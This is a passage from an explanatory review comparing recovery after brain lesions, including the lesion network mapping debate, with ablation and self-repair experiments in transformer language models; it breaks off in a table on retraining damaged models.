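Repeated scans during a task can show some of the changes that a lesion map leaves out. In *Dynamics of language reorganization after stroke* (2006), Saur and colleagues followed 14 patients with aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke. The patients listened to speech in the scanner an average of 1.8, 12.1 and 321 days after the stroke, and their language improved throughout.

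At the first scan, undamaged language areas on the left responded only weakly. By the second, activity had risen in both hemispheres and was strongest on the right, in the area that mirrors Broca's area. By the third, the peak had moved back to the left. Between the first two scans, patients whose activity rose more in that right-sided area also improved more (r = 0.88), and the correlation was higher for the supplementary motor area (r = 0.92). Both correlations are probably exaggerated, because they come from only 14 people and from the areas where the correlation was strongest.

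The weak response on the second day is consistent with diaschisis, though poor blood supply could also have reduced it. The later rise in the right hemisphere's response could reflect that hemisphere taking over function or a loss of inhibition. Magnetic stimulation, which Johansen-Berg and colleagues used to study hand movement, could show whether patients depended on the right hemisphere at day 12.

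Whatever the cause, language activity changed greatly between the second day and the twelfth, yet researchers routinely call both "acute". Karnath first tested patients for neglect at an average of 12.4 days, about when Saur's patients had reached their second stage. Neglect may follow a different course from aphasia, but researchers can't assume that a test in the second week comes before reorganisation.

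### Errors caused by the pattern of arteries

A second source of error, whenever patients are tested, is that strokes follow the territories of blood vessels, so neighbouring regions supplied by one artery tend to die together. Damage to a voxel that contributes nothing to a function may therefore correlate with the loss of that function, sometimes more strongly than damage to the voxels that matter.

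Suppose damage to either of two small areas, X or Y, causes a deficit. N lies between them and has no part in the function. In a group of 100 patients, 20 have strokes that destroy X and N, 20 have strokes that destroy Y and N, and 60 have strokes elsewhere. All 40 patients with damage to N have the deficit and none of the others do, so damage to N appears to predict the deficit perfectly. Damage to X predicts it less well, because 20 of the 80 patients with an intact X also have the deficit. The map therefore peaks at N. Testing the patients earlier or later would not correct this, and neither would recruiting thousands more with the same pattern of strokes. Researchers would need patients with damage to N but not to X or Y, or with damage to X or Y but not to N.

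Sperber and Karnath (2017), in *Impact of correction factors in human brain lesion‐behavior inference*, discuss two simulations in which maps were misplaced by about 16 millimetres, enough to wrongly point to a neighbouring fold of cortex. They object that neither simulation properly applied two corrections that analyses of real patients include. Good corrections can reduce such errors, but adjusting for lesion volume would not help in the example above if all the strokes were the same size.

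The timing of testing and the pattern of arteries can also affect the same map. If patients with damage to X recover and patients with damage to Y do not, a late map will shift towards Y. A difference between acute and chronic maps could therefore reflect recovery, even though the pattern of arteries displaces both.

### Lesion network mapping

Sometimes lesions in different places cause the same symptom, and an ordinary lesion map shows no common site. In lesion network mapping, researchers look for a network that connects the lesions. Janine Bijsterbosch, a radiology researcher quoted in The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, calls this "an attractive idea". The method requires only the outline of each lesion, so researchers can apply it to old scans of patients who never had their brain activity recorded.

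Researchers transfer the outline of a patient's lesion onto the brain scans of healthy people, often 1,000 of them, who have had functional MRI at rest. For each healthy person, they correlate the signal inside the outline with the signal everywhere else. They average these correlations to map the regions normally connected with the damaged site. They then combine the maps of all patients with the symptom and look for regions connected with most of the lesions.

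van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argue that this procedure gives much the same answer whatever the disorder. They reduce it to

LNM = Σ (M × C)

C is a table of the average correlation between every pair of regions in healthy people. Each row of M marks one patient's damaged regions. Multiplying M by C picks out the rows of C for those regions, and Σ adds them up. With enough scattered lesions, the sum includes nearly all the rows of C and approaches each region's total connectivity, which network scientists call its degree.

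A miniature brain with invented correlations shows the effect. Region H is well connected, while P, Q and T are not. One disorder follows damage to P or Q, and another follows damage to Q or T. The table excludes each region's correlation with itself.

| Rows of C added together | H | P | Q | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
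| First disorder: P + Q | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second disorder: Q + T | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both maps point to H, which no lesion has touched, because H is connected with everything.

van den Heuvel and colleagues reanalysed 102 published maps and found a significant trace of degree in 78. For several disorders, moving the lesions to random places barely changed the map, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between the real and shuffled versions. Nine general properties of C explained an average of 93 per cent of the variation in the maps for which they had lesion data. But the maps are not all alike. The average correlation between them, ignoring its sign, was 0.40, and a map for amnesia, in which about half the lesions were in the thalamus, hardly resembled degree at all (0.12). It closely matched the sum of the rows for the damaged regions, as the formula predicts when lesions cluster.

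Some researchers had already questioned the statistics of lesion-network mapping. With 1,000 healthy people, an average correlation only 0.22 standard deviations from zero reaches a t of 7, a common threshold. When van den Heuvel and colleagues tested 50 artificial lesions, an average of 64 per cent of voxels passed this threshold. Replying to an earlier critique, Cohen and Fox (2020) accepted that researchers choose both the number of healthy people and the threshold (*Reply: The influence of sample size and arbitrary statistical thresholds in lesion-network mapping*).

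### The replies and what the maps measure

Michael Fox, who helped develop the method, and Shan Siddiqi responded to the 2026 critique by reanalyzing their own data. In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Askham (2026) reports their view that the results support the method and that the critics overlooked specificity tests, which compare lesions that cause a symptom with lesions that don't. In the miniature brain, subtracting the map for lesions that don't cause the symptom from the map for those that do leaves only 0.1 at H, so most of the shared pattern disappears. Fox also concedes that his group never published a clear guide to these analyses.

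van den Heuvel and colleagues had considered specificity tests and doubted their value. They generated sets of artificial lesions, which had no symptoms attached, and gave some of them a slight tendency to overlap. When the average overlap was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, 64 per cent of the sets passed both the basic test and the specificity test. Passing can therefore mean only that the lesions cluster, which strokes do anyway because of the arteries. In a separate comparison with random lesions, 70 of 78 real maps showed no significant difference. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London, replies that this does not prove the maps contain no specific information, and he places the truth between the two sides.

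Predicting patients' deficits is a more useful test, but its results are disputed too. Salvalaggio and colleagues found in 2020 that lesion network mapping predicted deficits after stroke poorly. Cohen, Ferguson and Fox disagreed in *Lesion network mapping predicts post-stroke behavioural deficits and improves localization* (2021). To settle this, researchers could check whether network maps predict new patients' deficits better than lesion location does, using the same patients and statistical model for both.

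If the criticism holds, a map made from scattered lesions mostly measures how strongly each region is connected to the rest of a healthy brain, and a map made from clustered lesions measures the usual connections of the place where they cluster. Bijsterbosch thinks the pattern shared by different disorders may itself be interesting. Van den Heuvel and colleagues reply that it follows from the arithmetic, since a randomised C also imposes its own pattern on the results.

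In the formula, C comes from healthy people and M from the outline of the lesion, so a patient whose outline stays the same has the same network map on day two and a year later, even if the deficit has gone. Researchers can use the map to decide where to look for diaschisis, but they need recordings from the patient to tell whether a distant region has stopped working or has since recovered.

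## Ablation experiments in language models with fixed weights

A language model's weights, the strengths of its connections, stay the same during an ablation experiment, so the model can compensate for a lost component only quickly, without healing or practice. Researchers can also run the model on the same input with and without the ablation and record every component both times, which is impossible in an animal.

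### How a model scores the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens' vectors, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model divides each vector by a measure of its size, a step called normalisation, and uses the result to compute a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, the model assigns it e^d times the probability.

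Many ablation experiments use a name-completion task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure the margin, which is Mary's logit minus John's. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

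### What an ablation removes and how researchers measure repair

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output. In zero ablation, they replace it with zeros. This is simple, but later components may depend on the usual average output, so zeros can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. In mean ablation, they use the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name a head was passing on but kept the information that it was passing on a name. In resample ablation, they use the component's output on a different input. This keeps the output realistic, but the result depends on which input they choose.

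A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to a logit when everything else keeps its normal value. The total effect of ablating it is the change in the logit when later components are free to respond. If nothing responded, the logit would fall by exactly the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define self-repair as

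self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

If ablating a head that was helping gives a negative value, later components did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. The formula gives only the net result, so a value near zero could mean that no later component responded or that repair and breakage cancelled out.

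### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues traced name completion to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that one name appears twice, and others direct attention away from it. Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. When the researchers ablated all three, the logit difference between the remaining name and the repeated one fell by only 5 per cent.

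Other heads had begun to raise Mary's logit, and Wang and colleagues named the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these heads behaved much like the main ones, two copied both names equally, and two favoured John. The researchers also found two heads that normally lower the correct name's logit. They suggested that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that still work when parts are missing.

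McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers by replacing their outputs with those from 15 other prompts. In some cases a later attention layer's direct effect increased, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would also favour networks that still work when components fail.

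Late MLP layers compensated differently. They normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, an effect called erasure, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from weaker erasure, and the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92 per cent of the variance in compensation.

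Weaker erasure counts as self-repair even though no component has taken over the ablated component's function. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7x.

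### Normalisation and late neurons

Earlier experiments had used narrow tasks or removed whole layers, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads while models from several families processed ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, the text was a million tokens from its training data. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

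Part of it comes from normalisation and requires no other component to change its output. A head that promotes the correct token tends to push the vector in the same direction as other components do, so removing the head makes the vector smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component responds, then

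Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

For example, if a logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Self-repair is therefore 0.19, so a 2 per cent change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the lost direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide because the percentages vary so much. The offset also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank in 91 per cent of cases with resample ablation and in every case with zero ablation. Zero ablation may therefore cause some of the measured repair.

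A small number of neurons in the last MLP layer account for much of the remaining repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each layer, yet the most responsive neuron alone offset at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Many of these neurons had been erasing the head's output and erased less once the head was ablated. The neurons involved differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

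Rushing and Nanda also question the division between main and backup heads. In ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes move names without any ablation. They also do so when researchers give them the vector that the main heads normally receive. This suggests that the backup heads can always move names but do little in the name-completion task because earlier heads have already moved the name. Rushing and Nanda connect this to a broader hypothesis, iterative inference, in which the current vector is a rough estimate that each layer refines. The hypothesis does not fit every component, since induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, do not seem to benefit from self-repair.

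### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Ablating attention heads one at a time can miss a backup head, just as single lesions miss a function that either of two areas can support. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for backups by removing the main heads and then measuring how much more the other heads matter.

They tested the method on the three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small. In their version of the task, the intact model had a margin of 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, to 2.29, so the correct name went from about 13 to about 10 times as likely as the other name. The backups' combined direct effect on the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

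To check that the backups caused the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The drop was only about half the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct effect, presumably because other components then made up some of the difference.

For each candidate head u and a set of main heads M, the method calculates

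score(u) = size(z_M − z_M,u) − size(z − z_u)

Here z is the intact model's logits, and each subscript lists the ablated components. The size of a change depends most on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. An irrelevant head scores zero because ablating it has no effect with or without M. A head that matters equally in both conditions also scores zero, because its two effects cancel. A backup head scores high because ablating it does more damage when M is also ablated.

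Removing all of M at once captures a backup's interactions with any combination of the main heads. A complete analysis of 144 heads would require testing 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, whereas this method needs 284 evaluations: two for each of the 141 candidates and two shared by all candidates. However, it finds backups only for the set the researcher has chosen.

The method ranks a randomly chosen documented backup above another randomly chosen candidate 94 per cent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67 per cent of the time. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the backups respond to the loss of the original three heads rather than to damage in general. Holding normalisation fixed raised the figure to 98 per cent, so normalisation did not produce the result.

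The evidence from other circuits is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with measured repair in 12 tests involving four types of head. The correlation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected completed a circuit better than random heads, but they outperformed the next-strongest induction heads in only five of the models.

### Ablation as a dose

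Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has looked so irregular partly because ablations remove varying amounts of information. They tried to control that amount in four models that classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed from it in only one attribute.

Let a component's activation be a on the statement under test and a′ on its partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2, and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the activation to any value v then gives a dose of

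λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

At a dose of 1, the component has its normal value. At 0, it carries no information about which statement of the pair the model is processing. At −1, it has the value it would normally have for the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 4 and Δ = −4. The table shows the doses different ablations would give when the model reads the true statement.

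| Replacement | New value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Value from another true statement (resample) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Average over many statements (mean) | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 4 | 0 |
| Value from the false partner | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

In this example, resample ablation removes only part of the signal, while zero ablation more than reverses it. A researcher who reported only that she had "ablated" the neuron could mean either of these very different interventions.

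In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the dose to these core neurons and measured how much each later component supported the correct answer. This contribution, E, is the amount by which the margin falls when the later component takes the value it would have on the partner statement. Between doses of −1 and 1, it approximately follows a straight line:

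E(λ) = own + γλ

The component's own effect and its slope γ are constants. As the core signal weakens, a component with a negative slope (a counterweight) supports the answer more, and one with a positive slope (a relay) supports it less.

In the intact model, where the dose is 1, a component with an own effect of 1 and a slope of −2 contributes 1 − 2 = −1, so it opposes the correct answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes 1, and at a dose of −1 it contributes 3. Someone who measured the component only before and after an ablation might conclude that the ablation had switched it from opposing the answer to supporting it, although its contribution followed the same rule throughout.

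Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. To test whether the responses were linear, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was within 9 per cent of a component's range. They could also partly predict how steep a slope was, but not its sign, from how closely the core's output weights matched the later component's input weights.

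Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the three counterweights they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much higher estimate, because deleting an activation tends to shrink the vector, while replacing it with the opposite one does not necessarily do so.

Responses level off beyond a dose of −1, so the law may not predict the result of a zero ablation like the one in the table. The main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, with the answer read at a single position. Ahmad and colleagues also selected components whose weights linked them to words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may not outnumber relays elsewhere. On name completion in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

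### Repair in models of different sizes

A single figure for self-repair combines weaker suppression, stronger support from other components and normalisation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate them with the equation

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution to the margin that the ablation removes, and H is the harm, the amount by which the margin falls. R is the release of suppression, measured in heads that normally lower the logit of a name the model already favours. B is the backup response, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers. N is the effect of normalisation.

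In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest heads that retrieve the correct name triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from the backup response, 0.32 from release and 0.14 from normalisation.

Gupta and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Pythia family, which were all trained on the same data in the same order. They adjusted the ablations so that each model lost roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution, and tested all the models on 2,000 new sentences. Model size is the number of parameters, in millions (M) or billions (B), and the other values are in logits.

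| Model | Loss, D | Release, R | Backup, B | Normalisation, N | Harm, H | Share of loss repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

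The three smallest models more than made up for the loss, while the two largest made up for only about a third of it. The mechanism differed among the small models, with the 410M model relying mainly on release and the 1B model almost entirely on backup. A finding about the mechanism in one model may therefore not apply even to a slightly larger one from the same family.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the smallest models rely more on suppression because their middle layers favour the correct name too strongly and later heads correct the excess. Suppression removed the equivalent of 25 per cent of the final margin in the 410M model but only 5 per cent in the 12B model, so the smaller model had more suppression to release. This helps explain the difference between these two models, but not the strong repair at 1B and 1.4B, where release contributed almost nothing.

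The large models can have backups even if their backup response is small. When the researchers held selected backup heads in the 12B model at their normal outputs, the harm rose by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the attention heads was only 0.07. Harmful responses from some heads may offset helpful responses from others. A single head supplied at least 90 per cent of the positive response in the 1B model, whereas it took 34 heads to do so in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested whether opposing responses explain why the backup response declines as model size increases.

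Less repair in larger models could matter in practice because developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of the name-retrieving heads less precisely, 55 per cent of the loss in the heads' contribution carried through to the output of the 410M model and 91 per cent to that of the 12B model. Repair after this compression also declined with size in a second model family, OPT. However, all these results come from name completion with standard sentence templates. The researchers also tested only one trained model at each size, so some of the differences between neighbouring sizes could be accidents of training.

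### Recruited backups or released opposition

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that an ablation recruits. Ahmad and colleagues reply that the components already counteract the main signal in the intact model, so the ablation releases them rather than recruiting them. Neither side thinks the network builds anything new. With fixed weights, every component applies the same function to its input before and after the ablation. The two groups disagree about what that function looks like and what the component was doing before the ablation.

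Release clearly explains some cases, because suppression heads and erasing neurons lower a logit in the intact model and lower it less once the signal they respond to is gone. The backup name movers are harder to classify. As a group they already added 0.57 to the margin in Gong's intact model, so they were neither fully dormant nor, on balance, lowering it.

The dose law can accommodate such heads, but only because it counts any component with a negative slope as a "counterweight", even one that supports the correct answer. For example, a component with an own effect of 3 and a slope of −1 contributes 2, 3 and 4 at doses of 1, 0 and −1, so it supports the correct answer at all three doses. For such a component, "released opposition" means only that the main signal had been reducing its support, which is close to what Rushing and Nanda propose for the backup heads.

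The two accounts differ in their predictions for small doses. A dormant backup with a threshold should do nothing until the main signal has weakened enough, and then respond sharply, whereas a standing counterweight should respond to even a slight weakening. Ahmad and colleagues' results favour the counterweight, although they tested only five doses in the range where the law applies and acknowledge that another smooth curve might also fit. Gong and colleagues found that the backups responded more strongly as more name movers were removed. This also suggests a graded response, but removing whole heads one at a time is too coarse to exclude a threshold.

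Gupta and colleagues' experiments complicate the idea of release. They ablated the name-retrieving heads completely and, in a separate test, blocked those heads' output only where it entered selected later heads. With the selective block, the suppression heads suppressed less, as they should if they respond directly to the signal. The backup heads, which had responded to the full ablation, barely responded or contributed slightly less. They must therefore react to changes elsewhere in the network rather than directly to the name-retrieving heads. Their response could still increase linearly with the degree of ablation. Researchers could test this by varying the ablation of GPT-2's three name movers in small steps and measuring each of the eight backups separately.

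## Brain compensation and self-repair compared

Ablating a component of a language model is a hard intervention (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, *Causal Abstraction*, 2023). It fixes that component's output and leaves the rules of all the other components unchanged. Silencing a brain area has much the same effect at first, because downstream neurons still follow their old rules with one input missing. A month after a lesion, though, homeostatic recovery and relearning may have changed the rules in undamaged tissue, which cannot happen in a network with fixed weights.

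The table lists the main difficulties of brain experiments and whether each can occur in a fixed-weight network. The answers are inferred from how transformers work, not taken from a published comparison.

| Difficulty in brain experiments | Possible in a fixed-weight network during a run? |
|---|---|
| Homeostatic recovery | No, because thresholds and connection strengths stay the same |
| Relearning through changed synapses | No, for the same reason |
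| Relearning through a changed strategy | Possibly, over a long text |
| Vicarious takeover | Only in the weak sense that a backup does more of what it could already do |
| Fast compensation | Yes |
| Redundancy and degeneracy | Yes |
| Off-target disruption of later components | Yes, and it lasts as long as the ablation |
| Damage to passing fibres | Avoidable, because ablating one head leaves the other heads' outputs in place |
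| Degeneration of connected cells | No |

In the earlier threshold example, silencing area A stops the behaviour until circuit B's threshold falls from 10 to 6. In a fixed-weight network, the threshold would stay at 10 and the behaviour would never return, so waiting could not reveal that A was only permissive.

The choice of replacement value can reveal it instead. Suppose the cue appears on half the trials, and the experimenter replaces A's output with either zero or its average.

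| State, threshold 10 | A permissive: input with cue / without | A instructive: input with cue / without |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 11 / 4: correct | 11 / 7: correct |
| A replaced with zero | 7 / 0: no response | 7 / 7: no response |
| A replaced with its average | 11 / 4: correct | 9 / 9: no response |

Replacing A's output with its average preserves the steady drive but removes information about the cue, so only the instructive version fails. A drug that silences a brain area removes both the drive and the information. Real components are less clear-cut, and the average may be a value that the component never produces. In the instructive version, for example, A sends either 4 or 0, but the average is 2.

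### Compensation over time and across layers

Mouse premotor cortex and language models both compensate through existing connections. In Li and colleagues' mice, the neurons silenced with light themselves regained their selectivity once the light was off, because signals kept passing between the hemispheres until the mouse licked. In a language model, an ablated attention head does not recover, and other components change their contributions instead.

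During a forward pass, which calculates a single next token, a transformer runs each layer once. Signals cannot return to earlier layers, so only later components can compensate for an earlier one. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model, the attention heads and MLP of a layer run in parallel, so neither receives the other's output, and only normalisation could have compensated.

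The two-module networks that Chen and colleagues trained on the mouse task are an intermediate case, because they recovered with fixed connections but passed activity between the modules over time. A transformer's weights are also fixed within one pass, so the relevant difference is that it has no loop between components.

### When a model reads its own output

A model runs once for each new token it writes and then adds that token to its input, so each token can affect the ones that follow. Attention heads working on later tokens also use what the model calculated at earlier ones, so an ablation that lasts only while the model reads a question can affect the whole answer.

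*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether the timing of an ablation matters. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. Through a search, they found 54 sets of heads whose ablation made the answers resemble the speech of people with aphasia, as judged by a classifier trained on patients' transcripts. When they kept the heads' outputs normal while the model read the prompt and ablated the heads only while it wrote, 53 of the 54 ablations lost their targeted effect.

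Restoring one head in a set usually removed the resemblance to the targeted aphasia, but the classifier labelled 80 per cent of the resulting answers as machine-like scrambles and only 13 per cent as healthy speech. The experiment is good evidence that the aphasia-like pattern depends on damage during reading, but weaker evidence that a model can write normally while the heads are missing.

A model's own mistakes could mislead it further, or it could ignore them. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, though it damaged the input instead of the model. Garg and Beck deleted, replaced or misspelled parts of a text and found that models often still gave the right answer. One small transformer could do this with number sequences even though it was trained only on undamaged ones.

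To see where the repair happened, they replaced the model's internal values at particular positions in the text with those from the undamaged version. In the first of ten layers, replacing values at a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of replacing them at an intact one. A few layers later, replacements at intact positions had the larger effect. When they ablated all eight heads in one layer at a time, accuracy averaged across layers stayed close to normal, though ablating the heads in a particular layer could still have had a large effect.

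Garg and Beck treat this as related to self-repair but distinct from it. They did not test models on their own faulty output. An ablated model would have to detect its errors with the same damaged parts that produced them.

Over a long answer, a model might also change its approach, for instance by working through a problem in smaller steps. If a change of strategy counts as relearning, a network with fixed weights can relearn to some extent. But it loses any such gain when the researcher starts a new text.

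### Abnormal values and off-target effects

An ablation can disrupt a model's later components much as losing Nif disrupted HVC in finches. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input could produce. The model was not trained to handle such a state, so it may behave erratically.

This affects how we interpret repair as well as deficits. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in models, but then found that part of it was a by-product of normalisation. Replacing the output of one head in Pythia-160M with zero sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been raising that score. Only normalisation came after that head, so no backup can explain the increase.

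Garg and Beck's measurements suggest why large disturbances are hard to interpret. They moved a model's internal state in steps from its value on clean text towards its value on damaged text, and compared the change in output with a straight-line prediction. The prediction was accurate for small steps, but at the full distance its error was roughly four to eight times larger for inputs the model got wrong than for those it got right. This result is only a correlation and comes from damaged inputs, but it fits Ahmad and colleagues' finding that components respond almost linearly to ordinary doses and level off at extreme ones.

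Abnormal values do not always change the conclusion. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) ablated parts of five models with about a billion parameters each, and reported that zeros were more extreme than other replacement values but gave a similar distribution of results. If zeros, averages and values from other inputs all produce the same kind of error, an experimenter has less reason to suspect an artefact. Even realistic replacements can disrupt later components if they do not fit the rest of the input.

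The resemblance to an acute off-target effect is therefore close at the moment of the ablation, but not afterwards. HVC recovered most of its activity within a day, whereas a disrupted layer responds the same way every time the researcher runs the model.

### Suppressing heads and the Sprague effect

If an ablation makes a model lose the correct answer, then removing the heads and neurons that lower that answer's score might restore it, much as a second lesion restores orienting in the Sprague effect.

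The analogy is weak because the first loss usually has opposite effects on the suppressing part in the cat model and in a language model. In the numerical model of the cat, losing the right cortex makes the left side more active, and the left side then silences the right side. In a language model, suppressing components usually weaken once the signal they respond to is gone, so also ablating them helps little.

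Removing a suppressing component from the intact model would instead raise the correct answer's score. This would be an example of Kapur's paradoxical facilitation, in which damage raises performance above normal, but not of the Sprague effect.

Competition also works differently. The two sides of the cat's orienting system inhibit each other, whereas a later head in a model cannot act on an earlier one in the same forward pass. A true counterpart would need a component that suppresses the answer more strongly after an ablation. Gupta and colleagues' figures show an increase of this kind in the 1B Pythia model, but it was only 0.05 logits, and other components more than made up for it.

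A second intervention can also remove a symptom without restoring the function. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tried to reverse its ablations by removing a pattern associated with the targeted aphasia from the model's vectors. The targeted symptom disappeared in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of those answers were scrambled. Removing a random pattern worked almost as often. In cats, by contrast, cooling restored nearly normal orienting, but only at particular sites.

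### Controls possible only in artificial networks

The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out that researchers can record how every neuron in an artificial network responds to any number of inputs. Geiger and colleagues write that researchers can also measure and manipulate a network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". This access allows three controls that are impossible, or at best approximate, in an animal.

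Researchers can give a language model exactly the same input with and without an ablation. If they also turn off random word choice, any difference between the two runs comes from the ablation alone. A mouse tires, learns and loses interest between trials, so researchers have to average over many trials.

Researchers can also restore the original model perfectly. *Bridging Brains and Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used this to test the model OLMoE, which has 16 layers, each containing 64 blocks called experts. The model selects eight experts in each layer for each token. The researchers damaged one expert, tested the model, restored it and moved on to the next. For 1,020 of the 1,024 experts, the damage lowered the model's score on a grammar test, in most cases only slightly. An animal could not undergo a thousand separate inactivations without learning or injury affecting the later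 ones.

The most useful control is to freeze every later component at its normal output. Testing whether the loss of Nif disrupts song entirely through HVC would require removing Nif while making every HVC neuron fire as it would with Nif intact, which no available method can do. Researchers routinely do the equivalent in language models, and comparing the frozen run with an ordinary ablation gives the net effect of all later components' responses. Rushing and Nanda isolated the effect of normalisation by freezing everything else. Researchers can also change a head's output along only one route to a later component, which resembles silencing the ends of axons in one target area.

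Even these controls do not settle how important a component is. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head that contributes a lot, but whose loss the model fully repairs, is irrelevant or important but compensated for. Neuroscientists face the same question when an animal recovers completely from a lesion. The problem is smaller for researchers who only want to find a circuit's main components. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and partial repair seldom hides them, though borderline components are easier to misclassify.

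### Retraining after damage

The closest match to a chronic lesion is a model that researchers damage and then retrain, because its remaining connections can change through practice. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small models to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, removed the top half by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the models on the same task.

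Wang and colleagues made the comparison with rehabilitation themselves. They damaged the experts that mattered most for grammar in one copy of OLMoE and those that mattered most for meaning in another. They overwrote the experts' weights with random values instead of zeros, reasoning that damaged brain tissue often remains active. They then froze the damaged experts and retrained the others on everyday conversations.

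| Model and test | Intact | Damaged | Retrained | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
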